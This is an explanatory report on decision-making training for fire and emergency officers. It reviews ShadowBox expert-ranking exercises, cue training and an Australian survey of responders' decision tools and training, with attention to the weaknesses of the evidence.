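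Trainees read about a realistic incident, with maps and pictures. At several points they stop to rank three to six possible actions, goals, warning signs or pieces of information, and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same items and why. Their main task is to work out what the experts noticed that they had missed. When Hintze could not reconcile disagreements among the experts, trainees also saw the minority view.

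Klein's model implies that experts rarely rank options at a fire. His company sells a training exercise that uses ranking, but only to get trainees to compare their reasoning with an expert's. Trainees at a desk have time for this, and may later recognise at a glance what took them several minutes to work out on paper.

Hintze tested the method on 29 fire officers who had become lieutenants within the previous year. All of them worked through four incidents in a day, but only 14 saw the experts' answers. On the last incident, those 14 scored 86.9 for how closely their rankings matched the experts', and the other 15 scored 73.6, a statistically significant difference. Hintze did not adjust for how well each officer had done at the start, so the 14 may have had an advantage from the beginning.

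Klein and Borders then tried the method, with no instructor, to teach US troops to deal with civilians without provoking hostility. Three hours of training on paper brought the rankings of 59 Marines 28% closer to the experts' than those of a control group. One hour on a tablet improved the performance of 30 soldiers by 21%. ShadowBox's *Case Studies* describes the soldiers' gain as an improvement over the course of the training, so some of it may have come from getting used to the exercise.

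All of these tests measured agreement with experts, which is a reasonable sign that trainees are learning to think like the panel. But Hintze chose his panel for long service of at least 15 years. If most experienced officers overlook the same option, as firefighters did with ropes, trainees will learn to overlook it too and will score higher for doing so.

Klein and Borders, who evaluated ShadowBox, also have an interest in it. Klein founded the company that sells the training, partly through the online course site Udemy, and Borders worked there when they wrote the paper. They nevertheless believed that tactical decision games, in which a small group discusses an incident with a skilled instructor, teach better than ShadowBox, though they had no data to prove it. They thought ShadowBox's advantage was that it could reach many people when good instructors were scarce.

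An officer also has to notice warning signs, which a written incident describes for the trainee. Cue training teaches people what to look for. For example, researchers interviewed neonatal experts and then wrote a guide for new nurses. Klein and Borders argue that video can teach subtler cues than text can. ShadowBox's *Strengthening Cognitive Skills* promotes a video product called ExpertEyes for this purpose, but a company's description of its own product is not evidence that it works. A convincing study would show trainees film of fires they had not seen before, stop it, and ask them to predict what happened next. Their predictions could then be checked against what the fire did instead of against a panel's judgment.

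### What Australian responders say

Experiments with volunteers do not show what most responders learn or use. In *The current state and future needs of decision making*, Bearman, Hayes and colleagues (2025) surveyed 154 people in Australian fire, emergency and parks services and interviewed 36. The respondents volunteered after seeing publicity from their agencies and elsewhere, so they were probably more interested in decision making than most of their colleagues.

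About 69% said they mostly or always knew the right decision when they arrived at an incident, and about 79% said they mostly or always weighed up different options before deciding. At least 48% must have given both answers, so many respondents evidently saw no conflict between them. Perhaps they think of an answer at once and then check it, as the decision controls require. But people may also say they weigh options because it sounds responsible. Commanders on film, and those Klein interviewed in detail about particular fires, weighed options much less.

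Some interviewees described the risks of each approach. One said that people repeat whatever worked last time without exploring alternatives. Another had seen commanders use a structured analysis "to support their own bad idea". Commanders can misuse the decision controls in the same way, since someone set on an action can easily find a goal for it and expect it to succeed.

Respondents named 183 tools that their organisations provided to help them decide. About 44% were standard operating procedures, 24% were checklists and 19% were guidelines. Of the respondents, 69% found the tools clear and easy to use, but 31% complained that the tools did not apply in most situations, 29% that they took too long and 22% that they were too difficult. Nearly a quarter had trouble getting a tool when they needed it. A third regularly used tools that their organisation had not approved, often because these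 seemed more suitable or were quicker.

A tool that takes too long to use can make a decision worse even if its advice is sound, so checklist writers need to know how much time users will have. Wilkinson notes that checklists have improved safety in medicine, where a surgical team can pause before the first cut. A strategic group can do the same at the start of every meeting, but the first officer at a house fire has no natural pause. Bearman and colleagues note that novices tend to follow the steps strictly, while experts want room to adapt them. They found that, with a few exceptions, researchers had done very little to evaluate the common tools. Unofficial tools are popular, so an easy first step would be for agencies to compare them with the official ones in the same simulated incident.

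Most respondents (83%) said that they mostly or always followed their organisation's procedures, but half said that the best decision according to their experience sometimes contradicted those procedures. The most common reason for departing from a procedure was a shortage of people, mentioned by 60%. Training in when to use discretion does not solve this problem, because an officer at a rural station with one crew cannot follow a procedure that requires two, however good their judgement.

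Only 55% of respondents were sure they had received formal training in decision making, and another 19% answered "maybe". Sixty percent thought their organisation's training in general had improved their ability to make safe and effective decisions. But the same proportion thought its teaching on decision making was at least sometimes ineffective, and 29% said decision training had rarely or never changed what they did at work. These are respondents' impressions, which may not match how much they learned.

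Respondents preferred exercises and simulations to other kinds of training, and 71% ranked them first or second. Many interviewees also valued advice from experienced colleagues, which they had nearly always arranged themselves. One inspector recalled learning from mentors who had attended many fires from the 1970s to the 1990s. As those officers retire, a service that has not organised mentoring will lose knowledge that nobody wrote down.

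Agencies have little evidence to help them choose between these methods. Bearman and colleagues summarise a review which found that researchers had almost never evaluated the effects of decision training. The reviewers warned against assuming that practice is enough, since "it may merely make the imperfect permanent". An officer who repeatedly commands the same simulated fire without anyone pointing out mistakes may only become more confident in making them.
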